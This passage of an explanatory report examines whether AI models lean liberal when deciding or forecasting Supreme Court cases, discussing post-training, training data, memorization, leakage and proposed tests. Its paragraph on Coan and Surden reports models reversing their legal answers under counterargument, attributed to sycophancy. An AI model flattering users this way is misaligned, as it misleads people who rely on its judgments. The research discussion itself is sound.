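The answers were reasonably stable. For 31 models, the researchers changed the order of the options and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Scores in the court cases ranged from 0.73 to 0.99. But the researchers tested the effect of rewording the prompt or removing the assigned role only on survey questions. A model told to pretend to be a Supreme Court judge may imitate a typical justice instead of giving its own answer, which would make the judging question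 a little more like a forecast question.

### Survey answers are more liberal, but vary by issue

The models looked much more liberal when Aldahoul and colleagues told them to pretend to be voters. They answered 46 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a national survey of 60,000 people, and every model scored on the Democratic side of the resulting scale. The order of the models also changed. GLM 5 Turbo and Nemotron 3 120B were among the most central models as judges but among the most liberal as voters. A model's survey score is therefore an unreliable guide to how it would decide cases.

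A single score also hides large differences between issues. The table shows the positions of five of the models in the 2022 results on four issues that often reach the Court. On this scale, 0 is the position of the average strong Democrat and 1 is that of the average strong Republican.

| | Gun control | Immigration | Abortion | Police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median voter | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
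| GPT 5.4 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.05 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.58 | −0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 1.05 | 0.50 | −0.34 | −0.18 |
| DeepSeek Chat V3.2 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 1.11 |

Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Grok 4 were slightly more conservative on guns than the average strong Republican, and so was DeepSeek on policing. Grok 4 was more liberal on abortion than the average strong Democrat. Each score comes from only four to eight questions, so one or two answers can change it a lot. Still, preferences that vary by issue in this way wouldn't push every forecast to the left. For example, if DeepSeek's conservative lean on policing affected its forecasts in criminal procedure cases, the resulting errors would be conservative.

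### Does post-training create the lean?

Aldahoul and colleagues also looked for the source of the liberal answers. They compared base models with their post-trained versions in three families, including Llama 3.1 70B, the model Stiglitz fine-tuned to forecast votes. They used policy questions from the 2022 and 2024 surveys rather than court cases. Each version answered every question ten times, five with the options in reverse order, and the researchers used its most common answer.

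| Model family | Shift to the left after post-training, 2022 questions | Shift to the left after post-training, 2024 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 | 1.6 |

On the 2022 scale, strong Democrats averaged about −3.1 and strong Republicans about +4.2, so Qwen's shift of 3.4 points was nearly half the distance between the two groups. The base models were mostly near the center, although Llama was already between weak and strong Democrats on the 2022 questions, at −1.73. After post-training, all three scored about −2.75, close to the average strong Democrat.

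The post-trained versions also gave more consistently liberal answers, while the base models gave a roughly even mix of liberal and conservative ones. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that post-training creates the lean or greatly amplifies it, and that the original training text isn't the main cause.

The shift is large and goes the same way in all three families, so post-training very probably moves answers to policy questions. It's less clear that post-training creates the underlying lean. The base models' answers might be mixed more because the models do the task poorly than because they are moderate. In that case, post-training might bring out a lean the models had already picked up from their training text.

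The base models mostly gave the same answers when the order of the options changed, which is some evidence that they weren't just guessing. But a fourth base model, Mistral Nemo, always chose whichever option came first, and the researchers had to exclude it.

### Does the training text create it?

Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, put more weight on the training text. They used 32 Supreme Court cases from an earlier opinion survey, in which political scientists had asked between 1,500 and 2,158 people about each case. One case concerned a ban on large religious gatherings during the Covid-19 pandemic. The question summarized both positions on whether the First Amendment prevents a state from imposing such a ban, then asked "What do you think?" The Court had held that the First Amendment does prevent it, and 54 percent of the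 public agreed, with 77 percent agreement among Republicans and 29 percent among Democrats.

The researchers compared three things for each case:

1. They asked eight models the survey question 30 times each, using six versions of the prompt, and recorded how often each model sided with the Court.
2. They recorded the share of the public, of Democrats and of Republicans who sided with the Court.
3. They searched five large collections of training text for documents about the case. Llama 3 70B rated each document from 1, strongly against the Court's position, to 5, strongly for it, and the researchers averaged the ratings. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with a human reader's.

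They then calculated how closely the models' answers correlated with the text and with public opinion from case to case. The clearest results are for two versions of OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, because the institute publishes the text it trained OLMo on. Their answers had correlations of 0.57 and 0.63 with that text. GPT-4o, Gemma and the two Llama 3 models also had significant correlations with three of the five collections, though nobody outside the companies knows exactly what text those models were trained on. Most of the models had no significant correlation with public opinion.

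This test gives little support to the idea that models simply take the Democratic side in court cases. Only Llama 3 70B's answers correlated significantly with those of Democrats, at 0.48. But with only 32 cases, a correlation has to be about 0.35 or higher to be significant, so the test could easily miss a moderate one. Xu and colleagues also don't report how often each model chose the liberal side, so their results don't measure the size of any lean.

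A correlation with training text doesn't prove that the text caused the answers, because both might reflect something else about a case, such as one side having the stronger or simpler argument. Even the correlation of 0.63 accounts for only about 40 percent of the variation in OLMo's answers.

### The two explanations can both be right

Aldahoul and colleagues say that the lean doesn't come mainly from the training text, while Xu and colleagues say that models strongly reflect that text. These conclusions don't necessarily conflict, because a correlation shows only whether a model's answers rise and fall with the text from case to case, not whether the model is more one-sided than the text.

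Suppose that a collection of text leans slightly liberal, and a model trained on it leans strongly liberal after post-training:

| | Support in the training text (%) | Support from the post-trained model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Each liberal ruling | 55 | 90 |
| Each conservative ruling | 45 | 10 |

The correlation between the two columns is 1, so a researcher using this measure would find that the model follows its training text exactly. Someone who compared the model before and after post-training might find that most of the gap between 55 and 90 appeared during post-training. In this example, the training text determines which side the model favors, and post-training determines how strongly.

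Researchers disagree about how much post-training changes models' political answers. Xu and colleagues cite earlier research in which it changed them only slightly, and they found no significant correlation between OLMo's answers and the contents of two post-training datasets. The lack of correlation is weak evidence, because they found relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases in one dataset and 10 in the other. Post-training could also change a model's political answers without including any text about those cases. The measured shifts of one to three points are more convincing, at least for policy questions.

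Neither study settles the question for court cases. Aldahoul and colleagues didn't give their base models any cases to decide, and Xu and colleagues tested only post-trained models. Asking OLMo the 32 court questions before and after post-training would help, because its training text is also public.

### Abortion, affirmative action and precedent

A liberal answer in a court case may also come from a legal rule that has nothing to do with politics. Coan and Surden (2024), in *AI and Constitutional Interpretation*, a summary of their research for the website Lawfare, asked ChatGPT and Claude to decide *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, on the constitutional right to abortion, and *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, on affirmative action in college admissions. Both models gave the same results:

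| Instruction | Abortion rights | Affirmative action |
|---|---|---|
| No method prescribed | Upheld | Upheld |
| Decide as a liberal living constitutionalist | Upheld | Upheld |
| Decide as an originalist | Precedent overruled | Precedent overruled |

Living constitutionalists think the Constitution's meaning can develop as society changes, while originalists think it was fixed at adoption. Coan and Surden named the liberal justices William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall as examples of living constitutionalists to follow. The Supreme Court ruled against abortion rights and affirmative action, so the models agreed with it only when they had to use originalism.

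In the first row, the models chose the liberal side in both cases without any prompting. Coan and Surden report that the models were following existing precedent. *Roe v. Wade* had protected abortion since 1973, and *Grutter v. Bollinger* had allowed some use of race in admissions since 2003. A judge who cared only about keeping the law stable would have reached the same results, so the models' choices may not reflect a liberal preference.

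These two cases can't separate deference to precedent from a liberal preference, because the precedents were liberal in both. A researcher would need cases where the precedent is conservative, such as a request to overturn *Citizens United v. FEC*, the 2010 decision that allowed unlimited corporate spending on elections.

| Existing precedent | Result from a model that follows precedent | Result from a model that prefers the liberal side |
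|---|---|---|
| Liberal, as in *Dobbs* and *Students for Fair Admissions* | Liberal | Liberal |
| Conservative, as in a challenge to *Citizens United* | Conservative | Liberal |

Deference to precedent can also favor liberal outcomes at one time and conservative outcomes at another. When the Court overturns liberal precedents, a model that still follows them will look liberal compared with the Court. But *Dobbs* is now a precedent itself, so a model that follows existing law would reject a new claim to a constitutional right to abortion. Most cases don't involve a request to overturn precedent, so deference to precedent can't explain a liberal lean across a whole term.

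Both models also consistently reversed their answers when Coan and Surden presented standard counterarguments. Coan and Surden attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they seem to want to hear. If a model changes its answer after one round of argument, it's hard to treat the first answer as a settled preference.

It is fairer to give the model both sides' arguments before it answers. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), one model writes arguments for each party and another reads them and decides how a US, English or Irish court should rule. Unikowsky used real briefs in his test of Claude 3 Opus.

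The *Dobbs* experiment is small, with two cases and two models, and the Lawfare summary omits the full prompts and model versions. The models can also give different answers without either being obviously liberal or conservative. Coan and Surden asked both whether the Third Amendment, which restricts housing soldiers in private homes, would stop a state governor from moving into someone's house. ChatGPT's answer was no, because a governor isn't a soldier, while Claude's was that the amendment covered government officials generally.

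### GPT-4o as a rule-following judge

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) tested deference to precedent more directly. It repeated an experiment originally run with 31 US federal judges, this time using GPT-4o, a 2024 model that is now several generations old. Participants decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The four versions of the case paired a sympathetic or unsympathetic defendant with a lower-court decision that followed or departed from precedent.

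Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. Law students had responded the same way, while professional judges had responded to sympathy instead of precedent. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting GPT-4o to behave more like the judges, but none worked. They call it a formalist judge, meaning one that applies legal rules with little regard for who benefits.

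This makes deference to precedent a more plausible explanation for the *Dobbs* answers. It doesn't rule out a political preference, because sympathy for a war crimes defendant is a poor measure of liberal views and the case raised none of the issues that divide the Court. A model's rulings could be unaffected by a defendant's personal story and still favor one side on abortion or voting rights. It's unclear whether newer models decide cases the way GPT-4o did.

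### Current models may already know the answer

Newer models are harder to test on old cases because they may have memorized the Court's decisions. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave ten current models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, the facts and central question of 110 divided Supreme Court cases. In one condition, the researchers asked how "a U.S. Supreme Court justice" would answer, without naming a justice or describing the justice's views, and told the models not to use information from the actual opinion or outcome.

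The models gave the Court's answer in 91 percent of cases on average, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 97 percent. Always choosing the more common of "yes" and "no" would have matched the Court in only 57 percent. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly recalling the decisions. That seems right, because forecasters rarely do this well even on terms with many unanimous cases.

These answers are predictions, not decisions on the cases. But a model that recalls the result when asked to predict it may well also recall it when asked to decide the case, and its answer would then be weak evidence of its own preference. Telling the model to ignore the real outcome evidently isn't enough to prevent this.

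Recalling the actual outcomes would tend to hide a model's liberal lean. From 2006 to 2026, Republican appointees nearly always held a majority on the Court, so they won most of the cases that divided the justices by party. A model that recalled those outcomes would side with the Republican appointees more often than it otherwise would. If it also favored the liberal side in the cases it didn't recall, it could agree with both parties' appointees about equally, as most models in the 40-model test did.

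## Does the model's own view enter its forecasts?

If a study found that a model wrongly forecasts liberal votes more often than conservative ones, the model's own liberal views would be an obvious possible cause. At least three other causes could produce the same lean, so researchers need tests whose results would differ depending on the cause.

### Four explanations for a liberal lean

A model that would strike down a law could, because of that preference, overestimate the chance that the justices will. If so, its errors should lean in the same direction as its own answers on each issue, including in a conservative direction where those answers are conservative.

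Outdated law could affect forecasts because models learn from text written over many years. *Roe v. Wade* stood for 49 years before *Dobbs*, and a model that had read far more about *Roe* than about *Dobbs* might forecast as though *Roe* still applied. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) provides some indirect evidence that models struggle with changes in the law. The best model it tested identified overruled Supreme Court precedents correctly only 73 percent of the time, even though the test used cases with explicit overruling language. But the models did worse on older cases, and recent changes are more likely to mislead a forecaster.

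Press commentary may give a model a distorted picture of the justices. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) compares Republicans' and Democrats' answers to a questionnaire with models' predictions of those answers. The models mostly put Republicans' scores too high and Democrats' too low, and they exaggerated the difference more than people did. A model that similarly exaggerated the justices' differences would forecast too many conservative votes from Roberts and Barrett. Commentary would have to mislead the model in another way to produce a liberal lean, perhaps by passing on commentators' hopes that those two will join the liberals.

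Finally, the model may rely too much on legal argument and too little on what it knows about the justices, picking the side with the stronger brief and assuming that the justices will agree. This produces a liberal lean only if the liberal side's arguments seem stronger to the model than to the justices. Post-training may make the problem worse by increasing overconfidence, though overconfidence alone does not favor either political side. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six models before and after instruction tuning. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.7 percent, but expected calibration error rose by 13.1 percent.

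For each pair of explanations, there is an observation that would help to separate them:

| Pair of explanations | What to examine | What each predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Preference or outdated law | Cases where the older precedent is conservative | Preference: liberal errors. Outdated law: conservative errors. |
| Preference or press commentary | Cases with almost no press coverage | Preference: the lean remains. Commentary: it shrinks. |
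| Preference or legal argument | Cases where lawyers from both parties think the conservative side has the better argument | Preference: liberal errors. Argument: few or none. |
| Outdated law or press commentary | Forecasts from a prompt that states the current law | Outdated law: the lean disappears. Commentary: it remains. |
| Outdated law or legal argument | Areas where the law has not changed for decades | Outdated law: no lean. Argument: the lean remains. |
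| Press commentary or legal argument | Different justices in the same case | Commentary: errors on justices whom the press calls moderate. Argument: errors on any justice who votes conservative. |

These predictions are clearest if the lean has only one cause. If it has two or three, it should shrink in several of these tests without disappearing in any.

### Asking the same model both questions

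The simplest test of the preference explanation pairs a forecast question with a judging question:

1. Before the Court rules, the researcher gives a model the same case documents in two separate conversations. In one, the model forecasts each justice's vote. In the other, it decides the case itself.
2. The researcher repeats both questions many times, because models can change their answers easily, as Coan and Surden found.
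3. After the ruling, the researcher takes all the conservative votes, sorts them by the model's own answer in the case, and calculates the liberal error rate for each group.

The model has to write its opinion and forecast the votes in separate conversations, because a model that has just written an opinion for one side may forecast votes to match it. The prompt in the *Chatrie* test asked for both, so it couldn't be used this way.

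In an invented example, the justices cast 300 conservative votes.

| Model's own answer in the case | Conservative votes | Liberal errors | Liberal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 180 | 63 | 35% |
| Conservative | 120 | 24 | 20% |
| Total | 300 | 87 | 29% |

The model was 15 percentage points more likely to miss a conservative vote when it would have decided the case for the liberal side. If its error rate had been 20 percent throughout, it would have made 60 liberal errors instead of 87. If that rate is a fair guide to how often it would have erred anyway, its own view could account for at most about 27 of the 87 errors.

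The gap might also be chance. If the votes were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 5 to 25 points. If they carry only a fifth as much information as independent votes would, it runs from about −7 to 37. The model's own answer is the same for every vote in a case, so the test compares two groups of perhaps 20 or 30 cases each, and one term probably isn't enough to tell whether the gap is real.

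Even if the gap were certainly real, it wouldn't prove that the model's preference caused the errors. In some cases the liberal argument may look strong, which could lead the model both to decide for the liberal side and to forecast that the justices will. The next table divides the same 300 votes by how strong the liberal argument looks.

| Liberal side's argument | Model's own answer | Conservative votes | Liberal errors | Liberal error rate |
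|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks strong | Liberal | 150 | 60 | 40% |
| Looks strong | Conservative | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| Looks weaker | Liberal | 30 | 3 | 10% |
| Looks weaker | Conservative | 80 | 8 | 10% |

The totals match the first table, with 63 errors in 180 votes and 24 in 120. But among cases with equally strong arguments, the model's error rate is the same whatever its own answer, so the arguments account for the whole 15-point gap.

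Human forecasts could help to control for misleading cases. If FantasySCOTUS players also expected too many liberal votes in a case, the case was probably misleading for everyone. The players' forecasts should come from the same date as the model's. The comparison would miss any preference that the players share with the model.

Statistical forecasts are another possible control. Dickinson built models that use only data from oral argument, such as how many questions each justice asked and how they were worded. The models correctly predicted 73 percent of the justices' votes from the 1998 to 2015 terms, without any information about a justice's ideology, the parties or the legal issue. Such a model has no view about who ought to win. Stiglitz publishes live forecasts from his Experience Model, so researchers could record its probabilities for pending cases.

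The researcher would then compare cases with similar control forecasts and check whether the model's own answer still predicted its liberal errors. If it did, that would be better evidence of a preference, but not conclusive, because an argument might persuade language models without affecting people or oral argument data. Nobody seems to have published a paired test of this kind on the Court.

### What post-training does to a model's probabilities

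A researcher could also compare a base model's forecasts with those of its post-trained version, since post-training moved three families of models to the left on survey questions.

The nearest published experiment is by Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*. They wrote 60 short scenarios with no known outcome, such as whether a person will pass an exam. They asked each model for the probability of success and, separately, for the probability of failure, then calculated

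score = P(success) − [100 − P(failure)]

They interpret a positive score as optimism and a negative one as pessimism. In 11 pairs of base and post-trained models, post-training often changed the score substantially, but the direction depended on the model family. The score fell by 6 to 16 points in all five Qwen pairs and by 3 in the one Mistral pair, but rose by 15 to 41 points in all four Llama pairs and by 54 in the one Gemma pair.

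Two of these models also appear in the survey test by Aldahoul and colleagues, which makes a comparison possible:

| Model | Effect of post-training on political answers, 2022 questions | Effect on the OptimismBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 points to the left | Down 5.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 point to the left | Up 15.2 points |

Post-training moved both models' political answers to the left but moved their scores in opposite directions. A change in a model's opinions therefore seems a poor guide to how its probabilities will change, at least on questions that aren't about politics. The Llama figure is less certain because the base version gave a usable answer only about 60 percent of the time.

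The score probably doesn't measure optimism. It equals P(success) + P(failure) − 100, so it only shows whether the two probabilities add up to more than 100. A model that gives success and failure a 60 percent chance each scores +20, although it treats them identically. If it gives success a 70 percent chance and failure 30 percent, it scores zero, even if the true chance of success is 50 percent. A positive score could just mean that the model gives high probabilities to whatever outcome the question mentions.

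A model that overstates the chance of whatever outcome it is asked about can falsely appear to lean liberal if a researcher always asks for the chance of a liberal vote. To correct for this, the researcher can also ask for the chance of a conservative vote, subtract it from 100 percent, and average the result with the first forecast. If the model gives 60 percent for both questions, the two estimates of a liberal vote are 60 and 40 percent, which average to 50 percent.

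The answer format can also affect how base and post-trained models compare. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) found that base models were underconfident and post-trained models overconfident when they answered multiple-choice questions. When the models had to give a number instead, the differences were less clear, and in one comparison they reversed. A base model might therefore lean more or less than its post-trained version only because of the answer format. There seems to be no published comparison of base and post-trained models on justices' votes or any other political forecast.

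### Training a model to the left and to the right

A more direct experiment would be to train one copy of a model on left-wing text and another on right-wing text, then have both forecast the same undecided cases. If the left-trained copy gave Roberts a higher chance of voting liberal than the right-trained copy did, the political training would be the cause.

Researchers can already fine-tune a model to shift its political opinions. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) describes RightWingGPT, a model fine-tuned on 31,848 pieces of text from sources such as *National Review* and the books of Thomas Sowell, along with generated right-leaning answers. It moved to the right on four political orientation tests, and a matching LeftWingGPT moved to the left, but the tests measured opinions rather than forecasts.

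*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) comes closer to answering this question because it tested politically trained models on questions with a correct answer. The researchers further trained copies of RoBERTa, an early language model, on left- or right-leaning news and Reddit posts. The left-leaning copies were stricter about misinformation from right-leaning media and less sensitive to misinformation from sources such as CNN and *The New York Times*. The right-leaning copies showed the opposite pattern.

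This shows that political training can change a model's factual judgments, which makes an effect on forecasts more plausible. But the training text may have given the models new information as well as changing their political leanings, because partisan news describes rival outlets as unreliable. The same problem would affect an experiment on Supreme Court forecasts. *National Review* publishes information and predictions about the justices, so a model trained on it might change its forecasts because of what it learned about Roberts. To avoid this, the experiment should use political text that never mentions courts.

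The wording of the forecast question could also mislead researchers. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) tested fine-tuned models on pairs of directions, such as left and right, clockwise and counterclockwise, and east and west. Before fine-tuning, the model picked the option coded as right 47 percent of the time. Right-trained versions picked it 54 to 55 percent of the time and left-trained versions 39 to 42 percent. Fine-tuning did not noticeably change the choice between east and west, which have no link to political left and right. A right-trained model might therefore choose the word "conservative" more often, regardless of how it predicted a justice would vote. Asking whether the justice will affirm or reverse would avoid this problem.

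No published experiment seems to have asked politically trained models to forecast either the Court or elections, though a small or recent one would be easy to miss. A clear result would show that a preference can affect forecasts, but researchers would also need to measure the size of the effect to tell whether it explains an ordinary chat model's lean. Suppose moving a model four points along an opinion scale changes its forecast probability of a liberal vote by eight percentage points. If the effect is linear, a model one point left of center would have a lean of about two percentage points from this cause. If its measured lean were ten percentage points, most of it would need another explanation.

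### Removing names and adding commentary

Researchers can also change the prompt instead of the model. They could, for example, replace each justice's name with "a justice appointed by a Republican president" or just "a justice". If the lean comes from misjudging Roberts or Barrett, it should shrink when the names are removed. If it comes from the model's preference or from its confidence in legal arguments, it should remain, and might grow because the model has less other information to use.

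*Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (2025) used a similar method to test for memorization. GPT-4o-mini replaced real case names and citations with plausible invented ones and left the facts unchanged. Performance held up, which suggests that the models weren't just recognizing the cases. However, they were identifying what a court had held, which is quite different from forecasting a vote.

Hiding the justices' identities would be harder. The facts of a case about a President's emergency tariffs would reveal which Court is involved and who sits on it. The prompt would also lose useful information, so accuracy would probably fall. Both liberal and conservative errors might then increase, so the researcher would need to look at the difference between their rates, not just the number of liberal errors.

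A researcher could test the effect of press commentary by comparing forecasts from four prompts: the question alone, with briefs, with commentary, and with both. No published study seems to have done this. Stiglitz kept commentary out of his model's case files but didn't train a second version that included it. Isgur's model had the briefs and still forecast too many 6–3 splits, so briefs alone don't correct a mistaken view of the Court.

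Researchers would have to choose the commentary carefully, because small additions to a prompt can change a forecast a lot. When Cho and Koshiyama added one sentence of encouraging or discouraging background to their scenarios, the forecasts for the two versions differed by about 21 points for GPT-5.4 and 26 points for Claude Sonnet. If the commentary came mainly from liberal writers, a liberal shift would only show the commentary's influence. A fair test would use liberal and conservative articles separately and check whether they move the forecasts by equal amounts. It still couldn't remove the commentary in the model's training data.

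### When a forecast is really a memory

All these tests can fail because of leakage. A model may have read about a ruling that the Court issued before the model's training cutoff (the latest date its training text covers), and a model with web search may also find later rulings.

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, measured this leakage in 100 Supreme Court cases from recent terms. They asked Qwen3.5-35B whether the party that brought the appeal would win, and told it to answer as of a date between the oral argument and the ruling. They then split the model's written explanation into separate claims and checked when each one became public. They also measured how much each claim affected the forecast, by having the model predict again with different combinations of claims. Their leakage rate is

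leaked influence ÷ total influence

so if a claim that only became known after the cutoff date carries 30 percent of the total influence, the rate is 30 percent.

| Method | Leakage rate (%) | Forecast score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt states the date | 11.7 | 0.815 |
| Web search with a date filter | 32.5 | 0.835 |
| Web search, with every claim checked | 5.9 | 0.818 |

The score is 1 minus the Brier score, so 1 would be perfect. Scores barely changed as leakage rose. Zhang and colleagues conclude that leaked knowledge adds little in legal cases because precedents, statutes and briefs already provide most of what a forecaster needs.

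If the Court reversed at its average rate since 2007, a forecaster that gave every case a 71 percent chance of reversal would score about 0.80. The model did only slightly better, so it probably didn't remember many outcomes or get much from the legal material. The method covers only what the model writes, so it would miss a remembered outcome that influenced the forecast without appearing in the explanation.

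Larger and newer models seem to remember much more. The strongest evidence is still the test by Zheng and colleagues, in which current models nearly always gave the Court's answer in divided cases.

Other results suggest that recall has improved generally. SCOTUSblog's *ChatGPT and the Supreme Court, two years later* reports that ChatGPT answered 21 of 50 questions about the Court correctly in 2023, and OpenAI's o1 model answered 45 correctly in 2025. The 2023 version also claimed that Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established a right to same-sex marriage, when she had joined the majority. A forecast based on that mistake would have erred in the conservative direction. *Large-language memorization during the classification of United States Supreme Court cases* (Ortega, Joshi and Borkowski, 2025) had models sort opinions by topic and did not test whether they remembered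 outcomes.

Comparing a model's accuracy on decisions from before and after its training cutoff can show whether it relies on memory. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) reports that nine models were between 0.3 and 3.0 percentage points less accurate on recent European court decisions than on older ones. Two of the models had cutoffs too early to have seen any of the recent decisions, and they lost no more accuracy than the others, so there was no sign of memorization. This may not apply to the US Supreme Court, because people write far more about its rulings than about most European ones.

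Date filters on web search do not reliably prevent leakage. Zhang and colleagues also tested three models on 827 general forecasting questions that resolved after all the models' cutoffs. With date-filtered search, leakage rates were still 17 to 19 percent, because some web pages have the wrong date and others change after publication. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that the choice of questions can also leak information. Someone who asks in hindsight whether the Court will overturn a particular precedent may have picked that precedent because the Court did overturn it.

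Leakage can hide a lean because a model makes no errors on votes it has memorized. Suppose that, without leakage, a model would predict 30 percent of conservative votes as liberal and 15 percent of liberal votes as conservative. If it has memorized half of the votes in each group, the error rates fall to 15 and 7.5 percent, and the gap shrinks from 15 points to 7.5. If it has memorized 90 percent, the gap is only 1.5 points, which a study of a few terms could not detect.

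Leakage can also create a lean if the model has memorized more of one side's votes. For example, a model that would otherwise mispredict 25 percent of each side's votes might have memorized 60 percent of liberal votes but only 40 percent of conservative ones. It would then mispredict 15 percent of conservative votes as liberal and 10 percent of liberal votes as conservative.

The paired test is especially vulnerable to memorized results. Suppose a model has memorized the results behind 100 of 300 conservative votes. In those cases it gives the Court's conservative answer as its own and forecasts the votes correctly. For the other 200 votes, its own answer is liberal in half and conservative in half, and it wrongly forecasts a liberal vote 30 percent of the time in each half. Its liberal error rate is then 30 percent where its own answer was liberal (30 of 100) and 15 percent where it was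 conservative (30 of 200). Memorization produces this 15-point gap even though the model's own view has no effect on its forecasts.

The test should therefore use undecided cases, with forecasts recorded before each ruling. The term that began in October 2026 will provide about 60 such cases.

### Values or missing information

Some people would take a liberal lean in forecasts as evidence of the model's values. Their best argument is that a lack of information doesn't by itself favor either party. If a model guessed liberal in doubtful cases about guns, unions and prisons without support from the justices' records, that pattern would need an explanation, and the model's liberal answers to survey questions would be a reasonable candidate. The experiment with RoBERTa also shows that political training can affect judgments of fact.

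The opposing argument is that missing information often pushes errors in one direction. This happened with Stiglitz's model without oral argument data, and it could happen with a model whose information is mostly about an older, more liberal Court.

*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) gives this argument some support. It compares models' predictions of Kamala Harris's and Donald Trump's favorability in 2024 with polls. The models consistently overestimated Harris's favorability, while their errors about Trump were smaller and more variable. A model that simply favored Democrats should also have consistently underestimated Trump. The researchers suggest that the models had different information about the two candidates. A preference could still have contributed, since it might affect predictions about a favored candidate more than those about her opponent.

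The main disagreement is about whether the lean would persist if the model had better information. If providing the briefs, the oral argument transcript and the justices' voting records removed the lean, that would favor the missing-information explanation. But the model's preference might affect its forecasts only when it has little else to rely on, in which case both sides would be partly right. An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by giving left-trained and right-trained copies of a model either a short case summary or the full case file.

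| Explanation | Forecasts from a short summary | Forecasts from the full file |
|---|---|---|
| Values affect all forecasts | The copies differ | The copies differ |
| Values matter only when information is missing | The copies differ | The copies agree |
| Only missing information matters | The copies agree, but both may lean | The copies agree, with little or no lean |
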